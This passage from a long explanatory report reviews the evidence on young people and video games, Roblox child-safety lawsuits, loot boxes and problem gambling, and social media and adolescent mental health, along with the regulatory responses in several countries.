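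Winning a Switch lottery reduced psychological distress by about 0.18 standard deviations. Winning a PlayStation lottery reduced distress by 0.08 and raised life satisfaction by 0.15. Winners played about half an hour more a day than losers.

The effect of owning a console is larger than the effect of winning, because some losers got one elsewhere. If winning raised the share of people with a Switch by 30 percentage points, the average improvement of 0.18 standard deviations would come entirely from 30 people in every 100, who must have improved by an average of 0.60. Egami and colleagues estimated the effect of ownership at 0.60 standard deviations for a Switch and 0.12 for a PlayStation. The method assumes that winning improves people's mood only through the console, and not, for instance, because they enjoy being lucky.

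The researchers also analysed the survey in the traditional way, ignoring the lottery and adjusting for background. Two of the five estimates then linked gaming to more distress. Without the lottery, the survey would have suggested that gaming slightly harms mental health, whereas the lottery results suggested that it helps. Unhappy people may play more, which would explain the difference.

Only a quarter of the lottery entrants were aged 10 to 25, and not all of those were under 18. Younger people benefited more than older people from a Switch but less from a PlayStation. The study took place during the pandemic, when people were unusually distressed and had little else to do, so the benefits may be smaller in normal times. People who entered more lotteries were more likely to win, and the team could adjust for this only imperfectly. The gains shrank when people played for more than three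 hours a day, and the study cannot show what happens when someone suddenly starts playing for very long hours. It is good evidence against the idea that ordinary gaming makes most people unhappy, but it does not settle the dispute over gaming disorder.

### Strangers on Roblox

Roblox is an online platform where users, many of them children, chat and play games made by other users. Families across the United States have accused the company of misrepresenting the platform's safety and of letting sexual predators approach children through its games and chat. According to Carlson Attorneys' *Roblox Faces Growing Legal Scrutiny Over Child Safety Concerns*, a judicial panel combined the federal cases in one California court in December 2025. The court appointed lead lawyers for the families the next month, as Field (2026) reported in *Lead Counsel For Parents Appointed In Roblox MDL*. Another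 law firm, Kherkher Garcia, citing the panel, reports that 170 cases were pending on 1 July 2026.

State governments obtained binding commitments sooner. In April 2026 Roblox settled with Nevada, Alabama and West Virginia for a combined $35.8 million (Insurance Journal, *Roblox Settles With Three States For $35.8 Million Over Child Safety*, 2026). Alabama is spending its $12.2 million on police officers in schools (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Announces $12.2 Million Settlement with Roblox*, 2026). Mississippi settled in June for $14 million, most of it for teaching children about online safety (KFBK News Radio, *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million*, 2026), and Kansas has settled for $10 million (KSL, *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*). Roblox promised to check the ages of all users and to limit adults' ability to contact under-16s. Tennessee,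 Texas, Iowa, Florida and Nebraska were still suing in April (Claims Journal, 2026).

Police and court records can reveal this kind of harm years before surveys show a change in wellbeing. A case of grooming may leave messages, dates and a suspect, and a court can establish what happened to one child without studying any others. Surveys need far more people. Przybylski and Weinstein calculated that they needed 443 teenagers for a 99 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Detecting a correlation of 0.06, about the average that Drummond and colleagues found, would take roughly 5,000 by the same calculation. Surveys may also include very few victims of abuse, just as they may include very few people with vaping lung injuries, and some of those victims would not report the abuse.

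However, lawsuits cannot show how common the abuse is or whether Roblox is more dangerous than other platforms, because their number also depends on how many victims come forward and how actively lawyers look for clients. Lawsuits also do not guarantee a quick remedy. In a February 2026 court filing published by the Robert King Law Firm (2026), the families' lawyers warned that long proceedings could add to the children's trauma.

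### The dates for each worry

| Date | Violent content | Compulsive play | Contact by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded; Roblox launched in 2006 |
| Warning | 1993 at the latest | 2003 at the latest | 2025 at the latest |
| Evidence | 2000s, disputed | No agreed first study | No study with a comparison group; federal lawsuits combined in 2025 |
| Acceptance | None for violence; the American Psychological Association accepts a link with aggression in 2015 | 2019, disputed | None |
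| Rule | None in the United States; voluntary ratings in 1994 | 2003 in Thailand, 2011 in South Korea, 2019 in China | 2026, through state settlements |
| Effect | None shown | None shown | Too early to tell |

Compulsive play has the clearest negative response lag, meaning that rules came before firm evidence. If the WHO's decision is used in place of the missing evidence date, South Korea's rules came 8 years early and Thailand's 16, while China's daily limits came the same year. Using an early survey that linked heavy play to distress instead would shorten those gaps.

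The United States has no response lag for violent content because it never adopted a binding national rule, though the industry's ratings came years before most of the research. For contact by strangers, the lag is only about four months if it is measured from December 2025, when the lawsuits were combined, to the first state settlements in April 2026. That figure understates the delay, because Roblox had been open for about 20 years before the first of these settlements. The evidence lag can't be calculated for any of the three worries, because nobody recorded when half of young people first played violent games, played online or could receive messages from strangers in a game.

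## Loot boxes: a link with gambling found within a decade

A loot box is a package of random items in a video game, such as costumes, weapons or footballers, that players see only after opening it. Some games give loot boxes away as rewards, but many sell them for real money. Games had sold extras before, such as decorative horse armour in the role-playing game *Oblivion* in 2006, but buyers had known what they were getting. Loot boxes for sale were relatively uncommon before 2010, according to *Loot box consumption by adolescents pre- and post- pandemic lockdown* (DeCamp and Daly, 2023). By mid-2021, 77 percent of popular mobile games had them.

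One worry is that loot boxes lead children into problem gambling, or gambling so heavily that it damages a person's family, work or finances. Another is that game companies profit from children who already have that problem.

### Odds, resale and near misses

In the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a player pays $2.49 to open a sealed case. Most prizes are ordinary, but there is a very small chance of a rare knife that other players will buy for about $2,000. Suppose a player wants an item that turns up in one case out of 200. Getting it will take 200 cases on average, which cost about $500. But if every case is a separate draw, about 37 percent of players who open 200 cases will still not have the item. China requires games to publish their odds, but few children could work out the 37 percent from "0.5 percent".

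*Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) describes several other features that loot boxes share with gambling machines. *Dota 2* shows a row of spinning rewards that disappear one by one until a single prize remains, so players see the rewards they seemed to almost win. Gambling researchers call this a near miss, and it encourages people to keep playing. Other games sell their own currency, which hides how much each box costs in real money. In *Clash Royale*, the boxes can contain the game's currency, so players can keep buying boxes with their winnings and hardly notice that they are losing money overall.

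In some games, though, the prizes are purely decorative and players can't sell them. The researchers Drummond and Sauer checked the loot boxes in 22 games for five standard characteristics of gambling, such as staking money on an unknown outcome that depends at least partly on chance. They found all five in ten of the games.

### How many children buy them

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, has asked schoolchildren about loot boxes since at least 2018, but its questions have changed.

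| Year | Share of British schoolchildren | What the question counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31% | Had ever opened a loot box |
| 2019 | 23% | Had bought one |
| 2022 | 24% | Had bought one |
| 2023 | 21% | Had spent money or virtual currency on one |
| 2026 | 22% | Had opened one with their own money |

The 2018 figure comes from the Gambling Commission's *Young People and Gambling 2018 Report*, the 2019 and 2022 figures from DeCamp and Daly, the 2023 figure from the Gambling Commission (2023), and the latest from Mullan's *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money* (2026). In 2025 the Commission reworded its questions and warned against comparing the answers with earlier ones (*Young People and Gambling 2025*). The table therefore shows that buying has been common since 2019, but it cannot show whether buying has risen or fallen.

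The British culture department, DCMS, reports in *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) that 45 percent of nearly 2,500 children surveyed for the government had spent money on loot boxes. That is twice the Commission's 2026 figure, which covered only boxes that children had opened with their own money.

Boys are also much more likely than girls to buy loot boxes, which an average for all children does not show. DeCamp and Daly analysed a survey of randomly selected school classes in the US state of Delaware. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who had bought a loot box in the past year rose from 24.9 percent in 2019 to 31.6 percent in 2022. In 2022, 48.6 percent of boys and about 14 percent of girls had bought one.

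Loot boxes have no clear adoption date because the share of children buying them has never reached half in any of these surveys, though boys in Delaware came close in 2022. The best substitute is the share who know about them. In the Commission's 2018 survey, 54 percent of 11- to 16-year-olds knew that players could pay money or use in-game items to open loot boxes, according to TIGA, a trade body for the games industry. But children can know about loot boxes without buying them, so an adoption date of 2018 may be too early.

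### The link with problem gambling

Researchers looked at adults first. In a large survey of players aged 18 and over, those who spent more on loot boxes had more severe gambling problems, and other surveys repeated the finding. Before 2019 nobody had published such a study of adolescents.

Zendle recruited teenagers for the first survey by posting on about 100 Reddit discussion boards for games with loot boxes. The survey ran for five days just before Christmas, and the analysis covered 1,155 players aged 16 to 18. About 40 percent had paid for a loot box in the past month. Differences in loot box spending accounted statistically for 12 percent of the variation in problem gambling among these teenagers, compared with 5.4 percent in the earlier survey of adults.

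The sample was far from representative. Boys made up 88 percent of it, nearly half the participants were 18, and all had chosen to answer a post on a gaming board. The questions mainly covered loot boxes and gambling, so Zendle and colleagues could not tell whether some other trait, such as impulsiveness, explained the link. Unrepresentative samples are common in this field. DeCamp and Daly cite a review that found only four representative studies of loot boxes, two of them on young people.

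Wardle and Zendle (2021) dealt with some of these problems in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*. They surveyed 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 from a panel run by the polling company YouGov and weighted the answers to match the British population. The invitation did not mention gambling, so it was less likely to attract gamblers in particular. Only about a third of the sample was aged 16 to 18, so most of the evidence concerns adults.

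In the previous year, 12.1 percent of participants had bought loot boxes. Of these buyers, 16.9 percent met the threshold for problem gambling, compared with 1.8 percent of the others. Wardle and Zendle calculated that the odds of problem gambling were 11.4 times as high for buyers as for non-buyers. The odds are the number of people with a problem divided by the number without one.

They then adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity, which raised the ratio slightly to 12.0. Adding impulsiveness lowered it to 9.0, and adding 17 kinds of gambling, such as online betting and scratchcards, lowered it to 4.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 7.8. With other measures of gambling, such as how often people gambled or how much they spent, the ratio ranged from 3.2 to 8.8. Loot box buyers therefore had more gambling problems than others who gambled about as much, although the size of the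 gap depends heavily on the method.

Some of this link may come from the questionnaire. In another British survey, 79 percent of 11- to 24-year-olds called loot boxes a highly addictive form of gambling. Someone who thinks that way might count loot boxes when asked about losing control of their gambling, so heavy spending on loot boxes could raise their problem gambling score even if they never placed a bet.

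*Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) extends the research to younger children and to all spending inside games, using a survey of 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, with an average age of 14. The top 10 percent of paying players accounted for 61.4 percent of the money, spending on average about 14 times as much as the other payers. These heavy spenders had higher rates of gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but they did not come from richer families. However, only 103 pupils had gambled for money and answered the gambling questions, and the researchers had not validated their German translation of that questionnaire. Heavy spending extended to purchases other than loot boxes, so Meschik and colleagues argue that banning loot boxes alone may miss part of the risk.

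### Do loot boxes lead to gambling?

All of these studies are one-off surveys, so they cannot show whether the loot boxes or the gambling came first. A teenager may learn to enjoy chance rewards from loot boxes and move on to betting. A teenager who already gambles may find loot boxes attractive, or impulsive teenagers may do more of both.

Loot boxes could plausibly cause harm. Repeated exposure to the excitement of gambling can lead people to expect and need it, and people exposed to gambling in childhood are more likely to have gambling problems as adults. But it is equally plausible that people with gambling problems seek out loot boxes, because a box in *Counter-Strike* offers much the same experience as a slot machine.

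How to interpret Wardle and Zendle's adjusted figure of 4.4 depends on the direction of cause. If loot boxes lead teenagers to bet and betting leads to trouble, comparing teenagers who bet equally often leaves out part of the harm, and 4.4 is too low. If gamblers are drawn to loot boxes, the adjustment rightly removes the effect of gambling, and the remaining gap may come from traits the survey did not measure. Researchers who study violent games have a similar dispute over whether to adjust for aggressive temperament.

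National trends give little support to the idea that loot boxes have created many young gamblers. In the Gambling Commission's surveys, the share of children who had gambled with their own money in the past year was 39 percent in 2018, 31 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2026. Problem gambling was 1.7 percent in 2018 and 0.9 percent in 2026. Yet at least a fifth of children were buying loot boxes for most of this period. The samples changed, however, and the Commission says even the comparison between 2022 and 2026 is only indicative. A general decline in gambling could also hide harm to a small group, and a school survey would miss harm that appears in adulthood. Still, as with vaping and smoking, these figures are hard to reconcile with a strong effect on most buyers.

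Stronger evidence would come from following children who have never gambled and comparing those who buy loot boxes with those who don't. A ban in one country could provide a natural experiment, but only if companies obeyed it.

Zendle and colleagues argue that regulation may be justified whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, because companies would be either causing the problems or profiting from them. That is a reasonable case for acting, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If loot boxes create gamblers, the aim should be to keep children away from loot boxes altogether. If they mainly attract existing gamblers, spending limits and help for the heaviest spenders might do more good.

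### New product, old gambling laws

Belgium and the Netherlands acted in 2018, before Zendle and colleagues published their study of teenagers. Both countries could move quickly because their regulators applied existing gambling law. Belgium's regulator classified loot boxes as gambling, with fines of up to €800,000 for violations. The Dutch regulator ruled that some loot boxes were unlicensed games of chance.

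Neither approach worked well. Meschik and colleagues cite research that found loot boxes in more than 80 percent of the highest-earning apps in Belgium despite the ban. The ban is also a poor natural experiment, since Belgian children could still buy the boxes. In 2022 the highest Dutch administrative court rejected the regulator's reasoning in a case about the player packs in the *FIFA* football games. The Dutch government is now planning a ban.

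Britain reached the opposite conclusion from Belgium. Under the Gambling Act 2005, a game of chance counts as gambling only if the prize is money or something worth money. A knife from *Counter-Strike* can sell for thousands of dollars, but players of *Overwatch* could not trade their prizes. In both games a child pays for a random reward, so parents can learn little about the risk from a legal test based on the prize. Whether players can sell their prizes may still matter for harm, because a study of adults found some evidence that the link with problem gambling was stronger where they could.

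After the Gambling Commission published the 31 percent figure in 2018, several newspapers described loot boxes as a gateway to gambling. The Commission replied that its survey had not treated loot boxes as exposure to gambling, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *UK Gambling Commission* (2018).

A committee of MPs had urged ministers to treat loot boxes as gambling in law and to stop companies from selling them to children, Esports News UK reports. The government called for more research instead. In April 2021 an evidence review it had commissioned recommended doing this research before legislating, according to the University of St Andrews' *Loot boxes, microtransactions, and problematic play* (2023). In 2022 the government accepted that loot boxes were associated with gambling harms, but not that they caused them, and concluded that loot boxes did not meet the legal definition of gambling.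 It left protection to the industry and warned that it "will not hesitate to consider legislative change" if companies failed to improve.

The industry published its guidance in July 2023, and the government commissioned an independent evaluation the following year. PUBLIC, the research firm that managed the evaluation, wrote in January 2026 that the protections often failed to safeguard young players. The government published the results on 4 December 2026 and concluded that the protections had not been fully effective. A third of parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes. The games industry's trade body, Ukie, agreed to a plan for better age checks, clearer information, more awareness of the risks, and monitoring. The plan is due in late January 2027, and ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*), much as they threatened to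 in 2022.

Waiting for proof that loot boxes lead to gambling would have made more sense if the government had been collecting evidence on the question. Instead, it evaluated whether the industry's protections worked, which is useful to know but cannot show whether one causes the other.

Austrian courts, by contrast, have ruled three times in favour of consumers who sued companies over loot boxes. They found that loot boxes meet the legal definition of gambling, so sellers need a licence. Austria and Britain had access to the same research on young people, so their disagreement is mainly about the wording of their laws.

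Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for loot boxes. Brazil banned them in games aimed at under-18s from March 2026. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution, by 483 votes to 92, asking the European Commission to address loot boxes in a planned consumer law, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter. The Commission presented the proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s and make them show the real price of their virtual currencies, according to Petrov (2026) in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*. A separate reform could bring fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global turnover, Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*.

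Such a law would not need to settle whether a loot box is gambling, but it is unclear which games would count as aimed at minors. One example is a football game that both adults and children play. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and the games industry strongly opposes it.

### The dates

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2017 at the latest | The Gambling Commission sets out its concerns in a paper on virtual currencies and gaming. |
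| Adoption | 2018 | 54 percent of British 11- to 16-year-olds know that players can pay to open loot boxes. This stands in for use, which has not reached half. |
| Rule | 2018 | Belgium's regulator applies gambling law to loot boxes. |
| Evidence | 2021 | Wardle and Zendle find an adjusted link with problem gambling, in a sample that is mostly over 18. The first link among 16- to 18-year-olds dates from 2019. |
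| Acceptance | None | The British government accepts an association in 2022, but not a cause. |
| Effect | None shown | Most top-earning apps in Belgium still offer loot boxes after the ban. |

The evidence lag is 3 years and the response lag is minus 3, or 1 year and minus 1 if the 2019 study counts as the first evidence. The first link with gambling among teenagers appeared nine years after 2010, when few games sold loot boxes, and the adjusted link appeared two years later.

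The response lag is negative for Belgium because its rule came before the adjusted study, but the rule seems to have had little effect on what companies sold. Britain still has no binding rule aimed at loot boxes, five years after that study.

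## Social media: twenty years of use and a disputed verdict

Nearly every teenager in richer countries uses social media. Despite thousands of studies, researchers still disagree about whether it harms the average teenager's mental health. Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube let people keep profiles, post their own material and see other people's, usually ranked by an algorithm. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that American teenagers spend an average of nearly five hours a day on these platforms, about two of them on YouTube. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch are leading advocates of the view that the platforms do serious harm.

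### Two starting points

Facebook began as a site for college students and opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. Late that year, Pew found that 55 percent of American 12- to 17-year-olds who went online used a social network. That was about half of the whole age group, so 2006 is the adoption date.

In 2006, though, most teenagers reached these sites from a computer, often one shared with their family. Haidt and Rausch are more concerned with the period when teenagers began using the platforms on smartphones, which they date to about 2012. Pew put smartphone ownership among American teenagers at 37 percent that year, so it probably passed 50 percent about a year later. By 2022, 95 percent had access to a smartphone, according to the US National Academies' report *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024).

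The evidence lag is six years shorter if it is measured from 2012 instead of 2006, and the right starting date depends on the harm. The earlier date suits bullying and contact from strangers, since social media sites already exposed children to both in 2006. If the damage comes from lost sleep or from checking a phone all day, the count should start around 2012. The later date also fits the health data better, because depression among American teenagers did not start its long rise until after 2010.

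Social media has also kept changing. L.J. Shrum, a consumer psychologist quoted in Science News' *Social media harms teens’ mental health, mounting evidence shows. What now?*, believes Facebook is now far more addictive than in its first years and that newer platforms have copied and extended its methods. Findings from the early sites may therefore apply poorly to current ones.

### Direct harms and average mental health

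Some harms are easy to recognise. On social media, adults approach children for sex, classmates bully them, dealers sell them drugs, and criminals blackmail them with intimate pictures (sextortion). Haidt and Rausch call these direct harms and know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer them every year. The medical journal editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government in which 96 percent of 10- to 15-year-olds used social media. About 70 percent of the users had seen harmful content, and about 14 percent had experienced grooming behaviour.

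The total number of victims is much less certain. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply that rate to 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 and estimate 5.7 million victims a week, but 13 percent of 39 million is about 5.1 million. The rate for 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram also may not hold for 10-year-olds or for users of other platforms, though even a quarter of 5.1 million would be a very large number of victims.

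The dispute is about whether ordinary use harms teenagers indirectly, by gradually making them more anxious or depressed. Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether social media is safe for the teenagers who use it today from the question of whether its spread caused much of the rise in adolescent mental illness since the early 2010s. A product could be unsafe and still have contributed little to the rise.

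### The rise in depression after 2010

The psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues published the most influential early evidence online in November 2017 and in a journal in 2018. They combined two American school surveys, totalling 506,820 participants, with national records of suicides at ages 13 to 18. Depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicides all rose between 2010 and 2015, especially among girls. Teenagers who spent more time on phones and social media reported more depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, while those who spent more time on sport or seeing friends in person reported fewer. Changes in unemployment and the stock market did not match the rise.

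Trends in other countries are consistent with an international cause. In an international survey of 15-year-olds, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Gun violence in American schools could hardly explain these changes. But smartphones also brought streaming, constant news and games, and the survey cannot separate their effects from those of social media.

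The National Academies committee was more cautious, listing several possible explanations, including gun violence, climate change, poverty, isolation and parental attitudes, alone or in combination. It also looked at suicide rates since 1970. The rate among American 15- to 19-year-olds has risen and fallen over that time, with a low point in the 1990s and 2000s, so a series that starts around 2010 begins near the bottom of a cycle. Suicide has also become more common in almost every age group over the past 20 years, including among people who grew up long before Facebook.

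### Why a small correlation may matter

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reanalysed the two American surveys that Twenge had used, together with a British one, covering more than 355,000 teenagers in all. Analysts can combine survey questions in many defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis. They found that teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower wellbeing. But technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, which was similar to the association between wellbeing and eating potatoes.

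Haidt and Rausch object that such studies combine things that should be separate, since digital technology includes television and games, and wellbeing includes much besides depression. They point to a 2022 analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues that pooled 226 studies. It found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall wellbeing, but 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. The last two correlations are still small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in anxiety and 2 percent in depression.

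However, a small share of variation can correspond to a large difference in risk. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and that 40 of them are depressed, compared with 80 of the other 800. The risk of depression is 20 percent for heavy users and 10 percent for everyone else, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.12, and heavy use accounts for 1.5 percent of the variation. If heavy use caused the entire difference, 20 of the 120 cases would not have occurred without it.

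Kelly and colleagues (2019) studied 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, and about a quarter of the girls were heavy users. The children came from a British cohort that Orben and Przybylski had also used, so the two sides were partly describing the same people with different statistics.

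Neither statistic shows causation, since depression may lead girls to spend longer online. Orben and Przybylski's comparison with potatoes is fair on this point, because nobody thinks potatoes cause unhappiness, but it doesn't show that social media is as harmless as potatoes.

### Following the same teenagers

In a 2022 study, Orben, Przybylski and other researchers followed more than 17,400 teenagers and young adults between 2011 and 2018 to see how each person's life satisfaction changed. Social media use was associated with a drop in wellbeing at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys and about 19 for both. This association nearly disappeared when averaged over all ages. Among the older teenagers, both very light and very heavy users tended to be worse off than moderate ones.

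The girls' and boys' ages correspond roughly to puberty, which makes the pattern plausible. But some of the apparent peaks may be due to chance, so another team needs to find the same ages in different data.

Cohort studies differ on whether social media use leads to poor mental health or the reverse. In an American study of 6,595 adolescents aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. Analyses of another large American cohort found that rising use predicted depression, but earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. In *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers interprets the research the opposite way, arguing that young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support that interpretation, though they accept that some studies find effects in both directions.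 Effects in both directions are the most likely explanation.

Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that hours of use are a poor guide to risk, and that compulsive use, harmful content and a teenager's existing vulnerability matter more. If they are right, surveys that measure only hours will understate the risk to some teenagers and overstate it for others.

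### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the dates Facebook reached 775 American campuses, between 2004 and 2006, with a national health survey of students. This let them compare students who already had Facebook with students surveyed at the same time whose colleges did not yet have it. About 500 other students answered both the survey's questions and standard screening tests for depression and anxiety. Their answers showed that the survey was a reasonable substitute for the tests.

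Facebook's arrival at a college raised the share of students who met the criteria for anxiety or depression by 2 percentage points. This estimate comes from comparing whole colleges, so it includes effects on students who never joined but whose friends did.

The students were mostly over 18 and used an early version of Facebook on computers, without today's recommendation algorithms. Scott Cunningham, an economist who did not work on the study, considers it the best causal evidence available but adds that parents worry mostly about children of high school age and younger.

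Studies of fast internet cover younger people. Broadband reached different regions of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States at different times, and in all four countries mental health worsened after it arrived, mostly among the young and more among girls and women. A study in England found a similar effect on adolescents, strongest among those who spent over five hours a day online. Haidt and Rausch found one study in which mental health improved. It covers American broadband from 2000 to 2008 and attributes the improvement mainly to better local economies.

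Broadband made films, pornography and online games much easier to reach, as well as social media, so these studies have the same weakness as Thomas's study of television and smoking. The English result, however, points specifically to social networking sites. The American exception might mean that fast internet was harmless until people used it for social media, or that it does harm only in some economic conditions.

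### Quitting for a few weeks

Researchers have also run dozens of trials in which people quit or reduce social media use. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval includes zero, Ferguson concluded that the trials undermine the claim that cutting use would help adolescents. Another team pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found larger improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing.

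Much of the gap comes from how researchers group the trials. When other researchers divided Ferguson's studies by length, people who stopped using social media for less than a week felt worse (−0.175), and people who stopped for longer felt better (0.156). Withdrawal would explain this, as it does for smokers. However, the researchers divided the studies after Ferguson had published the overall result, so the pattern may be due to chance.

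The trials also cannot hide from participants whether they have quit social media, so some of the improvement may come from expectation. A volunteer who has read that Instagram causes depression may expect to feel better without it, and report feeling better. Most of the participants are adults, too. One of the more relevant trials recruited 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 and asked half of them to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. That group's depression, anxiety and sleep all improved compared with the other half's.

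The importance of an effect of 0.2 standard deviations depends on the assumptions. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing questionnaire with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, where a score below 41 indicates probable depression. About 7.7 percent of people would then score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, the share would fall by about a third, to 5.0 percent. The reverse change, from 5.0 to 7.7 percent, would be an increase of about half.

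The same calculation with Ferguson's 0.088 cuts the share only to 6.5 percent, about a sixth fewer cases. Both versions assume that everybody benefits equally, that the benefit lasts, and that results from volunteers apply to all teenagers. An effect of the size the trials found could matter to public health, but the arithmetic cannot show that social media had that effect on teenagers in the 2010s.

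### Harm at the scale of a generation

Haidt and Rausch emphasize effects that spread through whole groups, which studies of individuals miss. American teenagers meet in person much less than they used to, which affects even those without social media accounts.

A 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn used money to measure how much harder it is to quit social media alone than with others. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked what they would want if most other students also quit, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for everyone to quit together. More than half would have preferred a world without either app. Responses to a Pew survey were more mixed. A quarter of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and half said it hurt their sleep,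 but 74 percent of teenagers said it kept them in touch with what their friends were doing.

Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness. The National Academies committee reviewed much of the same research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, likewise note that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations.

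The two sides also apply different standards of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to use the standard of a civil trial, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. They argue that a mistaken warning would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until 16 to open accounts, whereas mistaken reassurance could leave millions of them ill. American judges reasoned similarly when they allowed the government to restrict leaded petrol because of a "significant risk".

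But social media, unlike lead, benefits many children. The National Academies committee notes that online friends can protect gay, lesbian and bisexual teenagers from loneliness when they live in places that do not accept them. Shutting these teenagers out may harm them, though that is no reason to leave bullying and sextortion unchecked.

By the civil standard of proof, the evidence supports the claim that heavy use does some harm to mental health. The college study, most of the broadband studies and the longer trials use different methods, and all point to harm. It is also plausible that social media caused much of the rise in depression, but the evidence for that is mainly timing.

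### What the companies knew

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been studying the question for years without publishing the results. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began reporting on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. In a 2019 presentation, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In the same research, 22 percent of the girls said that Instagram improved how they felt about their bodies. Facebook also estimated that 12.5 percent of its users, about 360 million people, struggled to control their use and that this harmed their health, work or relationships.

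Girls who blame Instagram for their unhappiness may or may not be right, and the National Academies committee warns that outsiders cannot check the methods behind the company's research. That research should still have been enough to justify an independent study, but nobody outside the company could design one unless they knew about it.

In 2023 another former employee, Arturo Béjar, revealed the survey on unwanted sexual advances, which more than 200,000 Instagram users had taken in 2021. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 28 percent had witnessed bullying on the platform in the past week and 13 percent had seen violent or disturbing images.

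Meta's strongest evidence took the longest to become public. In 2020 the company and the media research firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury, a trial in which a random group of users deactivated Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others than before. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the result, saying that bad publicity had influenced the participants. One employee reportedly warned that hiding the result would put Meta in the position of the tobacco companies. The trial became public only in November 2025, through documents from a lawsuit by American school districts.

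Meta's objection to its own trial is reasonable, and it applies to the published trials too. The trial also lasted only a week and studied Facebook users in general, so it is weak evidence about teenagers on Instagram. Still, publishing it in 2020, two years before the college study appeared, would have let other researchers repeat it with better controls.

Documents from other companies show more about direct harms. Snap, which owns Snapchat, was receiving around 10,000 reports of sextortion a month in 2022, and a member of its safety team thought most cases went unreported. A court filing by Nebraska's attorney general in 2024 describes TikTok research in which users blamed the app for lost sleep and poor school results. These documents come mainly from lawyers and campaigners who chose the most damaging passages. They are good evidence of what employees believed but much weaker evidence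 of how common the harm was.

### Age limits

The oldest age limit on social media has little to do with mental health. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 American law, restricts the data that companies can knowingly collect about children under 13, and most platforms have set their minimum age at 13 since it took effect in 2000. According to the National Academies committee, the threshold was a political compromise that drew on older rules for children's television. It also made research harder, because companies officially have few users under 13 and know little about them. Researchers have paid these children less attention, although the sensitive ages for girls in the 2022 study began at 11.

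Britain's first rule also came from privacy law. Under its Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies had to follow from September 2021, services that children are likely to use must have strict privacy settings by default, and companies should not nudge children into weakening them. The Online Safety Act of 2023 deals with harm more directly. Since July 2025 it has required platforms to protect children from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and Ofcom can fine platforms that do not.

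American states have passed their own laws. Utah's governor signed one in March 2023 that restricted under-18s' use of social media and gaming sites. Legislators replaced it the next year, and a federal judge blocked the replacement on free speech grounds. The First Amendment has limited regulation of social media much as it did for tobacco advertising and violent games.

Australia went furthest. In November 2024 its Parliament passed a law that requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten platforms, including YouTube, Reddit and the streaming site Twitch. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and the government has since proposed doubling that maximum.

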